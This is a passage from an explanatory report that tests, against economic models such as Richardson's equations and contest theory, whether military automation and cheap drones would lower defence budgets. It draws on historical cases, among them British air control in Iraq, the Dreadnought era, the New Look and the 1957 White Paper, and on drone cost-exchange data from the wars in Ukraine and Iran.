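Automation could raise or lower m. An army can copy a better program to all its drones in a day, so a small lead in software could become a lead along the whole front. Machines also don't panic or tire, which removes some of the luck from battle. But if an enemy finds one way to jam or fool that program, it can disable the whole fleet, however large, and that would lower m. Nobody can settle this from data yet. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions in 2006, so the model is better for working out what follows from an assumption than for forecasting a budget.

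Spending rises in proportion to the prize V, the difference in value between winning and losing. If a government thought losing a lead in military AI was 20 percent more dangerous than losing the old kind of contest, it would spend 20 percent more, even if every machine were cheaper.

Skaperdas and Vaidya also add a term, ψ, for an advantage in technology or geography. ψ is the favored side's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. When m is 1, each state spends ψ(1 − ψ)V, which is $100 billion when neither side has an advantage, $75 billion when ψ is 0.75, and $36 billion when ψ is 0.9. Each state spends less in a lopsided contest because extra weapons do less to change the outcome.

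If drones favor whoever is defending, they could reduce spending on both sides. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites Ukraine as possible evidence, because cheap drones and constant surveillance there have made massed armored attacks extremely expensive. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn expected cheap autonomous weapons to help defenders, who know the ground and don't need machines that can travel far. But he pointed out that drone swarms can destroy air defenses and open the way for an attacker's crewed aircraft. The balance between attack and defense could change with each new use of the technology, and a state is unlikely to cut its budget if it may lose its advantage in a few years.

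The price drops out of the formula only because the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two arsenals. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this rule with one in which the chance depends on the difference between them. Having 2,000 weapons against 1,000 gives the same chance of winning as two against one under the ratio rule, but a far better chance under the difference rule. Under the difference rule, lower prices can also start an arms race. Above a certain price, one more weapon adds too little to be worth buying, and neither state arms. Below that price, both want to arm, and whatever the two have bought, at least one would gain by changing its purchase.

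### States that react to each other

In the contest model, states choose once and know each other's costs. Lewis Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described states that react to each other year after year. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give his equations as

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

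Here x and y are the two states' levels of arms, and the left sides of the equations are how fast those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much the burden of its own arms slows its buildup, and g and h measure hostility that would exist even if the rival had no arms.

If the two states are alike, each stops adding arms when it has g/(a − k). If g is 10, k is 0.3 and a is 0.5, that level is 10/0.2 = 50. At that level, the rival's arms push each state to add 15 a year (0.3 × 50) and hostility pushes it to add 10, while the burden of its own arms pushes it to cut 25 (0.5 × 50).

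Now suppose automation makes arms easier to bear, and a falls by one-fifth to 0.4. The push to build is still 25, but the burden now offsets only 20 of it, so both states start building. Each state's additions prompt the other to add more, until both reach 10/0.1 = 100, twice the earlier level. At a = 0.35 the level would be 200, and at 0.3 or below the race would never settle. If the two states differ, the race settles only when ab > kl, meaning that the product of their burden coefficients exceeds the product of their reactions to each other's arms.

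The effect on the budget depends on what x measures. If x is money, spending doubles. If x is the number of weapons, and the burden fell because each weapon costs 20 percent less, spending rises by 60 percent, from 50 to 80 in units of the old weapon price. In this model, spending always rises when weapons get cheaper, provided that the rival's weapons stay just as frightening.

That proviso may not hold, because a cheap drone may frighten the rival less than the expensive aircraft it replaces. If fear per weapon also fell by a fifth, to k = 0.24, the states would stop at 62.5 weapons each, and spending would be 50, the same as before. So Richardson's model predicts higher spending only if a dollar's worth of cheap weapons is more threatening than a dollar's worth of expensive ones. That is probably the case if commanders choose the cheap weapons because they get more military power per dollar.

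Faria and Martynyuk add a delay, since governments need time to gather intelligence, argue about budgets and build factories. They find that even states whose restraint outweighs their fear can fail to settle if they react too slowly, because each is responding to an out-of-date threat. The longest delay they find safe is a third of what an earlier study calculated. With the numbers above and rates measured per year, the balance at 50 holds only if the delay is shorter than about two years. With a longer delay, the lead swings back and forth between the two states by growing amounts. Fighters take much longer than two years to buy, while a factory can change a small drone in months, so automation might make arms races steadier in this one respect.

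### Do rivals really match each other?

Statistical support for Richardson's equations is weak. *Is there an arms race between Greece and Turkey?* (Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith, 2005) reported that attempts to estimate the model had generally failed. Greece and Turkey ought to be a good test, as neighbors with a long-running dispute. The paper found that their military spending was linked over the long run, but not in the form that Richardson's equations require.

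Dunne and Smith (2007), in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races*, offered two reasons the tests do poorly. States react more strongly in some periods than in others, and two-country models ignore the other countries each state worries about. They also warned that researchers concentrate on races in quantity between similar states because those are easiest to measure, although races in quality between unequal opponents may matter more. A race to write better targeting software, for example, would be hard to detect by counting weapons.

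Studies of many countries find a clearer pattern. *Impacts of neighboring countries on military expenditures* (Yesilyurt and Elhorst, 2017) examines the defense burden, which is military spending as a share of the economy, in 144 countries from 1993 to 2007. When the burden of a country's neighbors was 10 percent higher, its own was about 2.4 percent higher in the same year. The country's own burden in the previous year mattered more, with a coefficient of 0.633 against 0.244 for the neighbors. Together the estimates imply that if neighbors permanently raised their burden by 10 percent, the country would eventually raise its own by about 5 percent. This suggests that a buildup shrinks as it spreads from one country to the next.

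Some of this may not be rivalry. Neighbors can raise spending together because they face the same threat, or because they are allies who have agreed to spend more. Yesilyurt and Elhorst compared eight maps of which countries react to which, and in one of their two datasets, a map that linked only sworn enemies had almost no statistical support. The best-supported map in that dataset linked countries that share a land or sea border, and assumed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council react to every country.

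A weak response to a rival's spending is still consistent with the contest model. In the example with a $400 billion prize, if one state raised its spending from $100 billion to $110 billion, the other's best reply would be to keep spending almost exactly $100 billion. Both spend heavily because the prize is large, and neither has to match the other's yearly changes. These tests are therefore better evidence about Richardson's model than about whether cheaper weapons would lower budgets.

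The defense analyst Paul Scharre doubts that military AI is an arms race. He argues, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, that AI is a general-purpose technology, that military spending on it is growing far more slowly than spending in a real arms race, and that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. If he is right, there is less reason to fear runaway spending. But the contest model doesn't require a race. Even if two states spend a constant $100 billion a year, cheaper weapons won't reduce their spending.

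### A simulated race for autonomy

*Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a master's thesis done at TNO, a Dutch applied research organization, simulates the competition. *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) describes the same model. In the model, a leading nation starts out richer, with more and better autonomous systems. A rising nation has a faster-growing economy and accepts less human control, so it needs fewer people per machine and trains them for less time. Each nation estimates the other's fleet, with an error of up to about 25 percent, decides how far ahead it wants to be, and buys accordingly.

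The model simulated 30 years 5,000 times, with different assumptions each time. A run counted as an arms race if either nation's defense spending rose by more than 50 percent within five years. The winner was the nation with the more effective fleet at the end.

| Policy | Runs that became arms races | Races the leading nation won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Both nations cap autonomy | 29% | 12% |
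| Leading nation hinders its rival | 10% | 87% |
| Both hinder each other | 0% | |

In about 79 percent of the races with no policy, both nations' spending surged. The cap, which required a person to approve each action a machine proposed, made races less common. But because the nations could no longer compete on how well their machines acted alone, they competed on numbers, which suited the rising nation. Hindering a rival meant, for example, cutting off its chip supply or luring away its scientists.

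Wilmes and van Waas also found that races were more common when nations reacted quickly to each other. This could be consistent with Faria and Martynyuk's finding that slow reactions upset the balance, because Wilmes and van Waas counted sharp rises within five years, while Faria and Martynyuk studied whether arms levels ever settle. Nations that react fast could build up arms steeply and then stop.

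The 40 percent is a share of simulated runs, not the probability of a real arms race, and a different range of assumptions would change it. The model leaves out war, trade, diplomacy and the cost of hindering a rival. The experts consulted were all based in the Netherlands and affiliated with its defense sector. More seriously for the question of savings, the model has no version in which the same two nations compete with crewed weapons, so it can't show whether automation raises or lowers their spending. Its most useful result is that limits on quality can push spending into quantity.

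### If fewer soldiers die

Machines that keep soldiers out of danger could also make governments more willing to fight. Kallenborn made this argument, and Wilmes and van Waas listed it among the reasons to worry about autonomous weapons. A leader who expects few soldiers to die has less to fear from voters or the army, and may start or continue a war that he or she would otherwise have avoided or ended.

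Fewer deaths could raise spending even without more wars. Governments weigh the lives they put at risk, although those lives don't appear in their budgets. Suppose each state in the $400 billion contest values its expected deaths and injuries at $20 billion a year and therefore spends only $80 billion in money, which keeps its full cost at mV/4, or $100 billion. If machines took over all the dangerous work for the same money per unit of force, each state would buy more force until its full cost was $100 billion again. All of that would now be money, so its defense budget would rise by 25 percent.

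*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) provides the best evidence against the idea that cheaper wars mean more wars. It uses 75 years of data on conflicts and military spending in 161 countries. A 12 percent increase in spending, about the average yearly change, was associated with 3.4 percent fewer deaths among the country's own forces and 1.8 percent more battle deaths overall. Conflict was no more likely in the next few years and about 2 percent less likely ten years later. Benmelech and Monteiro concluded that the cost of war has little effect on how often it happens. The strongest predictor of conflict in one year was conflict the year before.

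Their data can't show what happens when one side risks almost nobody, because casualties fell by only 3.4 percent and the same spending also raised the enemy's losses, which should discourage war. The average also combines opposite results for different types of government. The increase in spending went with a 3.6 percent lower long-run risk of conflict in democracies and a 0.84 percent higher risk in autocracies, which are more likely to be building up for an attack.

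Even a small increase in the risk of war would matter for the budget. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite an estimate by Joseph Stiglitz and Linda Bilmes that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States $4 trillion to $6 trillion. If machines that cost nothing replaced a tenth of the active-duty force, the federal government would save about $30 billion a year. If the yearly chance of another commitment on that scale rose by 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points, the added expected cost would cancel the saving. Automated wars might cost less than those two did, so the increase needed to cancel the saving could be somewhat larger.

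### When spending would fall

Savings are most likely on jobs where the need is fixed. A base has a certain number of gates to guard, and a port has a certain amount of cargo to unload. If such jobs took up 20 percent of a budget and automation halved their cost, the government could cut the budget by 10 percent without making its rival any stronger.

Spending could also fall if the rival could not get the technology. When one state's weapons cost a tenth as much as the other's, each state in the $400 billion contest spends about $33 billion, a third of what it would spend against an equal. The advantage has to last, though, and a poorer rival may still be able to keep up. In a second model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, each state divides its resources between arms and ordinary production. If the two are equally productive and m is 1, the poorer state buys as many arms as the richer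 one, by giving up a larger share of its income, as long as it has more than a third of the richer one's resources. Losing a rival altogether reduces spending more. World military spending fell from the early 1990s until 2001, after the Soviet Union broke up, but cheaper weapons did not cause the breakup.

A legislature can also cap the budget. A cap at the current level saves nothing, as Britain's steady budget and shrinking forces showed, so the cap has to be lower. In the contest model, a lower cap leaves a state only slightly worse off. If one state limited itself to $80 billion instead of $100 billion, its rival's best response would be to spend about $99 billion, and the capped state's chance of winning would fall from 50 to 45 percent. It would lose $21 billion in expected winnings but save $20 billion. Cheaper weapons could make such a cap easier to defend in public, because at half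 the price $80 billion buys 60 percent more weapons than $100 billion used to. However, the rival's arsenal would nearly double at the same lower price.

The largest savings would come from an agreement. If both states in the example gave up their weapons and split the prize, each would still expect to get $200 billion and would save the $100 billion it spends on weapons. Halving their spending by agreement would save each state $50 billion a year without changing either one's chances of winning.

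Each would also be tempted to cheat. If one state kept to $50 billion, the other could secretly spend $91 billion, raise its chance of winning to 65 percent, and end up $17 billion better off than if it had kept the agreement. So the states would need a way to check on each other, and automation makes that harder. The United States and the Soviet Union could count missiles. Inspectors can count drones too, but they can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets, and an update could change that the next day. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that replacing remote-controlled weapons with autonomous ones would make agreements much harder to verify. A limit on total spending would avoid the software problem, but the states would then have to trust each other's budget figures.

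## Have armed forces saved money before by replacing soldiers with technology?

In the twentieth century, Britain tried three times and the United States once to spend less on defense by relying on new technology and fewer troops. The machines were not autonomous, but each did work that soldiers or sailors used to do. In theory, such savings last if the rival cannot get the technology, or if the government holds its budget down even if the rival gets it. The opponents ranged from tribesmen with rifles to the Soviet Union.

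### Air control in Iraq

At the end of the First World War, Britain had 420,000 men in Iraq, which it had captured from the Ottoman Empire and went on to govern under a League of Nations mandate. Much of the country rebelled in 1920. According to *Air Control*, by the military historian James Corum, ending the revolt cost £40 million, 1,040 soldiers were killed or missing, and an estimated 8,450 rebels died.

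Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), offered to hold Iraq with aircraft, a few armored-car squadrons and a small number of British and local troops, at a fraction of the cost. He also needed a job for the RAF, because the army and navy wanted to absorb it. Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, adopted the plan in 1921. According to Hansard (1922), the record of parliamentary debates, Churchill hoped that Iraq and Palestine together would cost £9 million to £10 million in 1922–23. The War Office's first estimate for 1921–22 had been £32.5 million.

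The figures below cover only Iraq, come from a ministerial answer in Hansard and are not adjusted for inflation. The battalion counts are for infantry, including Indian troops and local levies, on April 1, the start of each financial year.

| Year | Cost to Britain | Cost to Iraq's government | Battalions | RAF squadrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1921–22 | £20.7 million | £0.4 million | 43 | 5 |
| 1922–23 | £7.2 million | £0.5 million | 15 | 8 |
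| 1923–24 | £5.7 million | £0.4 million | 13 | 8 |
| 1925–26 | £4.0 million | £1.1 million | 8 | 8 |
| 1927–28 | £2.1 million | £1.1 million | 5 | 5 |

Britain's yearly cost fell by 90 percent. British prices fell by about a fifth over the same years, so the real drop was slightly smaller.

Aircraft account for only part of the savings. The RAF took command on October 1, 1922, after most of the battalions had left, and nearly three-quarters of the fall in cost had come by the end of that financial year. Britain was also still demobilizing from the war. The combined cost of Iraq and Palestine had already fallen from about £75 million in 1919–20 to £40 million in 1920–21, before Britain adopted the air plan.

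Churchill withdrew battalions from Iraq in 1921 and 1922 because he expected aircraft to take their place, and he sent more squadrons as the troops left. He told Parliament that air power was "the great factor in these reductions", but also that aircraft and local troops "would be quite useless but for policy". By policy he meant the new Arab government under King Feisal, which gave some Iraqis a reason to keep order themselves. A later thesis, *The Legacy of Air Control*, treated the argument about cost savings as unresolved.

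Iraq's government took on some of the cost, and its share of the combined bill rose from 2 percent in 1921–22 to 34 percent in 1927–28 as its army grew from three infantry battalions to seven. Corum wrote that India's budget, not Britain's, paid for the Indian troops in Iraq, which would mean that part of Britain's saving was a cost shifted to India. The ministerial answer, however, counts spending on Indian troops as a British cost. Even with Iraq's share included, the total fell by 85 percent, so most of the saving was real.

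The Treasury's figures leave out the people the RAF bombed. Peter Sluglett (1976), in *The Royal Air Force in Iraq*, described how officials tried in the autumn of 1923 to collect taxes around Samawa, in southern Iraq, for the first time in many years. John Glubb, a British intelligence officer, reported that the tribes were "exceptionally poor" and short of water, and suggested talking to their leaders. Instead, officials gave the sheikhs 48 hours to appear and leave a deposit for their tribes' good behavior. Two of the three who came said they no longer controlled their people. The RAF then bombed the area for two weeks, killing 144 people and wounding an unknown number.

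The air commander admitted in a report on the operation that it had seemed necessary, before punishing the tribes, that "some definite instance of insubordination should take place". A senior officer in London wanted that passage removed before other departments read the report.

No reliable death toll exists, partly because the RAF learned to report casualties in vague terms. In 1924 the government told Parliament that aircraft always dropped leaflets before an attack, but Corum found that warnings were inconsistent in practice. Accuracy was also poor. On India's Northwest Frontier in November 1928, 102 of 182 bombs missed the target villages. Sluglett argued that bombing also became a substitute for administration, because it was quicker than investigating a grievance. On this account, the occupation was cheap partly because Britain spent little on governing the people it bombed.

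Britain still needed forces on the ground. The RAF bombed the capital of the Kurdish leader Sheikh Mahmud for several months with no noticeable effect on his supporters' morale. His men camouflaged their camps and moved at night, and Britain took three years to drive him into exile, using columns of soldiers and police as well as aircraft. But the rebels had no aircraft and no industry to build any, so they could not force Britain to buy better bombers, and the occupation was still getting cheaper in 1927–28.

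Britain could not repeat the saving everywhere. When Arabs in Palestine revolted in 1936, the RAF's commander there, Arthur Harris, proposed dropping a large bomb on each village that "speaks out of turn". The army refused. Palestine was more urban than Iraq, and the outside world would have heard about the bombing. Britain sent thousands of troops instead.

### Fisher's navy and the Dreadnought

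British navy spending doubled in ten years, from £17.6 million in 1894–95 to £36.9 million in 1904–05, according to Hansard. Admiral John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in October 1904, and promised to keep Britain's lead at sea for less money. According to Angus Ross's study of Fisher's motives, *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Fisher planned to scrap old ships and keep newer reserve ships ready with two-fifths of a full crew. Submarines would guard the coast, and a few squadrons of fast, heavily armed cruisers, later known as battlecruisers, would replace many slower ships in protecting the empire's trade.

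Portsmouth dockyard built HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that made Admiral John Fisher famous, in little more than a year and finished it in 1906. Its heavy guns were all one size, unlike those of earlier battleships, and steam turbines made it faster. The Admiralty put its price at £1.68 million, compared with about £1.5 million for the previous type. William White, who had once headed the navy's ship design, thought the official price was probably a gross underestimate.

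The table shows total navy spending (Hansard 1914) and British and German spending on new warships (Hansard 1911). Prices rose only a few percent over the decade, so the figures are a fair guide even without adjusting for inflation.

| Year | British navy, total | British new ships | German new ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1904–05 | £36.9 million | £11.3 million | £4.3 million |
| 1905–06 | £33.2 million | £9.7 million | £4.7 million |
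| 1906–07 | £31.5 million | £8.9 million | £5.2 million |
| 1907–08 | £31.3 million | £7.8 million | £5.9 million |
| 1908–09 | £32.2 million | £7.4 million | £7.8 million |
| 1909–10 | £35.7 million | £9.6 million | £10.2 million |
| 1910–11 | £40.4 million | £13.1 million | £11.4 million |
| 1913–14 | £48.8 million | | |

Under Fisher, naval spending fell by £5.6 million, or 15 percent, in three years. But £3.4 million of that came from building fewer ships, which had as much to do with diplomacy as with technology. Britain had settled its quarrels with France in 1904, and Japan had destroyed much of Russia's fleet by the middle of 1905. In 1906 the new Liberal government cut that year's order from four Dreadnoughts to three, according to Hansard.

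Fisher scrapped old ships but kept most of the sailors because he wanted them to crew new ones. The scrapped ships had crews totaling 30,748, but an MP in Hansard (1905) doubted that this many men were now free for other work. The navy had 130,130 men in March 1905 and 126,933 in March 1909, a drop of 2.5 percent, according to Hansard. By March 1914 it had 145,601 men, according to Hansard (1957).

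The financial savings did not last either. The navy spent £20.5 million less over the five years to 1909–10 than it would have at the 1904–05 annual level, then £29.1 million more over the next four.

Historians disagree about how far the Dreadnought was to blame for the naval race. Arthur Marder, whose books from the 1960s set the standard account, thought Britain had already identified Germany as its main threat and built the ship in response. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert later argued that Fisher was mainly trying to protect a worldwide empire on a tight budget, and that he cared more about battlecruisers and submarines than about battleships. John Brooks suggested that the Dreadnought was a blunder. The Admiralty's old policy had been to let other navies innovate first and then outbuild them. Brooks argued that by going first, Fisher's team encouraged the rivalry it wanted to avoid,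 and that one more step in the old style would have delayed the race without endangering Britain.

Ross rejected that view. He thought Fisher built the Dreadnought as a stopgap until battlecruisers had been proven. Stopping battleship orders altogether would have left the shipyards short of work, and the navy would have learned nothing from more ships of the old type.

Germany was expanding its navy before the Dreadnought existed. According to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 already aimed at a fleet of large warships two-thirds the size of Britain's. Germany's 1906 law adopted the new type and set a rate of three large ships a year, which rose to four in 1908. Bönker also noted that other rivals and financial limits drove British policy until well after 1906, so for several years only Germany was really racing.

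The German figures in the table support a middle position, that the Dreadnought did not start the race but probably made it more expensive. Spending on new ships grew by about 10 percent a year in 1905–06 and 1906–07, before the Dreadnought could have had much effect on costs. It grew by 14 percent in 1907–08 and by more than 30 percent in each of the next two years, as Germany built the larger ships and then more of them. The Dreadnought also gave Germany a better chance of catching up, because it made older battleships obsolete and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. It is impossible to say how much of the acceleration would have happened anyway, since the 1908 law was also a political choice to build faster.

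Britain won the race, entering the war in 1914 with 45 Dreadnought-type battleships and battlecruisers built or under construction to Germany's 26. To pay for them, the government raised taxes in the People's Budget of 1909, which set off a constitutional crisis. Talks on limiting the fleets failed for good in 1912 because Britain wanted to keep a clear lead at lower cost and Germany would not accept that.

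### Eisenhower's New Look

President Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, six months before the Korean War ended. He wanted to balance the budget and cut taxes, and he feared that heavy military spending would weaken the economy, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *The “New Look” in Foreign Policy*. His policy, known as the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons to get what one official called "more bang for the buck". The United States might answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike at a place of its own choosing, so it would not need an army large enough to fight another Korean War.

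General Andrew Goodpaster, who took part in the review behind the policy, said that saving money was one of its attractions for Eisenhower, according to Air Force Magazine (2016). The Army shrank from 1.5 million soldiers to 1 million by 1955, while the Air Force received 40 percent of the military budget, according to an essay in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. The armed forces as a whole shrank from 3.5 million to 2.47 million by 1960, according to the history blog Weapons and Warfare.

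That is a cut of 29 percent, but much of it came from the end of the Korean War. Troop numbers had peaked at more than 3.6 million in 1953 and would have fallen after the armistice under any policy. Still, in the years before the Vietnam buildup, the force did not return to its pre-Korea size of about 1.5 million. It averaged 2.8 million from 1953 to 1965, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The “New Look”*.

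Defense spending fell after the Korean War and then stayed near $40 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation, while the force kept shrinking. The Eisenhower administration never reached its own targets. Each member of the smaller force cost more, partly because bombers and missiles were expensive and getting more so. American consumer prices rose by about a tenth between 1953 and 1960, so a flat budget meant a modest real cut. Defense also fell from 64 to 47 percent of federal spending, but much of that drop came from growth in the rest of the government.

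The Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons and was building the means to deliver them. In October 1957 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket developed as a long-range missile. Eisenhower did not think the United States was in a space race and considered the reaction excessive. But Congress, the press, scientists and the defense industry pressed him to do more, and he agreed to raise military spending above what he thought necessary.

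Soviet missiles also weakened the case for a small army, because a threat to answer a minor attack with nuclear weapons is less believable when the other side can answer in kind. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, had been arguing since 1956 for forces that could fight limited wars. President John F. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, accepted that argument after 1961 and strengthened conventional forces while continuing to buy nuclear missiles. The nuclear weapons meant to replace part of the Army became an additional expense, much as RQ-4 drones later did when they flew alongside the U-2s they might have replaced. The Vietnam War increased troop numbers again from 1965.

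### Britain's 1957 White Paper

Harold Macmillan became Britain's prime minister in January 1957, soon after the country's failed attempt to seize the Suez Canal. He told his defense minister, Duncan Sandys, to make a "substantial reduction in expenditure and manpower" (Time, *Economize & Modernize*). That April, Sandys published his White Paper, a statement of government policy, and introduced it in Parliament as a five-year plan (Hansard, 1957).

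Under the White Paper, Britain would rely on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union and end National Service, its system of conscription. Britain had about 700,000 men under arms, slightly fewer than half of them conscripts, and the plan was to cut this by nearly half, to about 375,000 volunteers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind Britain’s New Defense Policy*, the last conscripts would join in 1960 and conscription would end in 1962.

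Missiles would also replace some aircraft. The government decided that the RAF was unlikely to need any fighter more advanced than the P1, which became the Lightning, and stopped work on later designs. Some accounts exaggerate these cuts. A lecture published by the Royal Aeronautical Society named three projects that writers often say the White Paper cancelled, although all three had ended before Sandys began work on it.

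The planned cut in spending was much smaller than the cut in troops. Defense estimates fell 7 percent, from £1.6 billion in 1956–57 to £1.483 billion in 1957–58. The new figure was 13 percent below the £1.7 billion that the old plans would have required. In June 1957 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the saving would come "not in money but in men", and that the government had warned the country not to expect vast reductions in later years because new weapons were expensive to develop and build.

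Governments can pay conscripts less than they would earn elsewhere, so replacing them saves the defense budget little, and volunteers have to be paid enough to join. The larger gain went to the rest of the economy, which got the men back as workers. The end of conscription also could not explain much of the first year's saving, since the call-up had three more years to run. Davies and colleagues found that the real budget held steady, which gives no sign of a lasting cut.

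Technology was only one reason Britain could manage with fewer troops. Its empire was shrinking, and colonies that became independent no longer needed British garrisons, so Britain could have made some of the cut without missiles.

The plan centered on Blue Streak, a British missile meant to carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union from a fixed site. It needed liquid fuel and took several minutes to prepare, while Soviet missiles could destroy its launch sites with only a few minutes' warning. The Spectator's *Defence* (1960) called it "already obsolete" in February, and the government canceled it as a weapon that April, before any had flown. Its cost had risen from £6 million to £120 million, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Blue Streak*, but that source is hostile and doesn't break down the figures, so the increase is best treated as a rough indication.

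Britain still wanted a nuclear deterrent, so it arranged to buy Skybolt, an American missile that bombers would launch. The United States canceled Skybolt in 1962, and Britain bought American Polaris missiles and built submarines to carry them. In five years Britain had committed itself to three systems for the same job. The opposition had complained in 1957 of "undue dependence on the ultimate deterrent" (Hansard, 1957). The opposition was right at least that a force with fewer soldiers and aircraft would find it hard to stop paying for missiles.

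### Why Iraq was different

| Attempt | Troops | Spending, in money of the day | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air control in Iraq | 43 battalions in 1921, 2 in 1929 | £20.7 million in 1921–22, £2.1 million in 1927–28 | Rebels with no aircraft |
| Fisher's navy | 130,130 in 1905, 126,933 in 1909, 145,601 in 1914 | £36.9 million in 1904–05, £31.3 million in 1907–08, £48.8 million in 1913–14 | Germany, from 1906 |
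| New Look | 3.5 million in 1953, 2.47 million in 1960 | Near $40 billion a year after the Korean War | Soviet Union, which launched Sputnik in 1957 |
| 1957 White Paper | About 700,000 in 1957, 375,000 planned for 1962 | £1.6 billion in 1956–57, £1.483 billion in 1957–58 | Soviet Union, whose missiles made Blue Streak vulnerable by 1960 |

Large numbers of troops left in every case except Fisher's, so departures alone do not explain why only the Iraqi saving lasted. It lasted because Britain did not have to keep buying better weapons to control Iraq. Biplanes from the First World War were good enough to bomb villages year after year. Battleships, bombers and missiles had to match a rival's, and a rival with factories could build new ones in a few years. Fisher's saving had disappeared six years after he took office, and Blue Streak was out of date three years after the White Paper.

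Iraq was also a small part of the military budget. It cost £7.2 million in total in 1922–23, less than a quarter of what the navy had spent in its cheapest year under Fisher. A modern equivalent would be using drones to watch a border or patrol against lightly armed groups, which takes a small share of the budget of any country preparing to fight another major power.

The New Look may still have saved money compared with keeping a large army as well as the nuclear force, which Eisenhower's critics wanted and Kennedy later moved toward. Eisenhower refused to pay for both for several years, against the advice of some of his own generals, who found it hard to argue about defense with the commander of the Allied invasion of Europe. The bomb gave him a reason to cut the Army, but the budget stayed down because he refused to spend the money elsewhere, and his refusal weakened after Sputnik frightened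 Congress.

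## Have cheap drones made war cheaper in Ukraine and Iran?

Drones have made it much cheaper to destroy a tank or attack an air base, but the wars in Ukraine and Iran have both been very expensive. This is partly because defenders also have to pay to stop the drones, and partly because armies have mostly used drones alongside their soldiers, shells and missiles, and their opponents have copied the drones.

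### The price of stopping one drone

Analysts compare the two sides' costs with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what a defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it. A ratio above 1 means the defender spent more than the attacker.

The usual example of a cheap drone is the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven Iranian drone that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes. Russia builds its own version. Most estimates put the Shahed's price between $20,000 and $50,000, though Ukrainian intelligence put the Russian version at about $70,000 in 2025. The Patriot system's newest interceptor missile costs the US Army about $4 million. Ukrainian companies sell small interceptor drones, which chase and destroy Shaheds, for around $2,500 each. The table assumes a $35,000 Shahed.

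| Defense | Cost to the defender | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 114 |
| Two Patriot interceptors | $8 million | 229 |
| One interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 |
| Four interceptor drones | $10,000 | 0.29 |

A defender spends more than a hundred times as much as the attacker if it shoots down drones with Patriots, but less than a third as much if it uses interceptor drones. On the night of September 7, 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine, which at $35,000 each would have cost at most $28 million. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost $3.2 billion, while sending four interceptor drones at each would have cost about $8 million.

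These figures cover only what each side fires. Radars, launchers and crews cost extra, and a crew with interceptor drones needs to be near the Shahed's path to catch it.

### Why the ratio can mislead

A defender who spends $4 million to stop a $35,000 drone may still be making a good decision, because the drone might have destroyed something worth far more. Let c be the price of a shot, p its chance of stopping the drone, q the chance that the drone would otherwise hit its target, and D the value of the target. A first shot is worth its price if

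p × q × D > c

Suppose a Patriot stops a drone 90 percent of the time and the drone would otherwise hit its target half the time. The shot pays for itself if the target is worth more than about $8.9 million. A second shot helps only in the 10 percent of cases where the first one misses, so the target has to be worth ten times as much, or $89 million. A commander should therefore fire two Patriots to protect a $140 million F-35. A third shot would be a waste unless the target were worth almost $900 million.

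An interceptor drone that works half the time pays for itself if the target is worth more than $10,000. If a crew fired four at a Shahed, all four would miss about 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for one Patriot, and they would cost 400 times less. This assumes that the crew has time for four attempts and that one miss doesn't make another more likely, though bad weather could make all four miss.

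The attacker also pays for the drones that don't get through. At $35,000 per Shahed, each hit costs $350,000 if one drone in ten gets through, and $700,000 if better defenses cut that to one in twenty.

Defenders often fire more than one interceptor at a missile. The newsletter Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology* counts 361 interceptors against 339 Iranian missiles in June 2025, or about 1.1 per missile. But American forces fired 30 Patriots at 13 missiles aimed at al-Udeid air base in Qatar, even though Iran had warned of the attack. At $4 million per Patriot, the defense cost more than $9 million per Iranian missile.

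An interceptor's price also understates its value when interceptors are scarce. A Patriot fired at a drone can't stop a ballistic missile the next day, and Park wrote for CSIS in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that there is no good alternative to Patriot and the longer-range THAAD system for that job.

### Ukraine and Russia

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, armies used small drones almost entirely for surveillance. The Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026) describes how both sides then began attaching grenades to them. Next came first-person-view (FPV) drones, one-way weapons that an operator flies into a target while watching live video. They can destroy armored vehicles and bunkers. As each side learned to jam the other's radio links, engineers connected some drones to their operators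 with thin fiber-optic cables and programmed others to fly part of the route on their own.

Production grew quickly. Ukraine's defense ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025 for some $2.6 billion, or roughly $580 each. Ukrainian officials spoke of more than 7 million drones of all kinds for 2026. President Vladimir Putin said Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, and their totals don't cover the same types of drone.

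Better drones cost more. A simple radio-controlled FPV drone costs $400 to $500, and a fiber-optic one has typically cost about twice that. Software that lets a drone finish its attack after losing contact with its operator can cost less than $100 for the simplest modules and much more for advanced ones.

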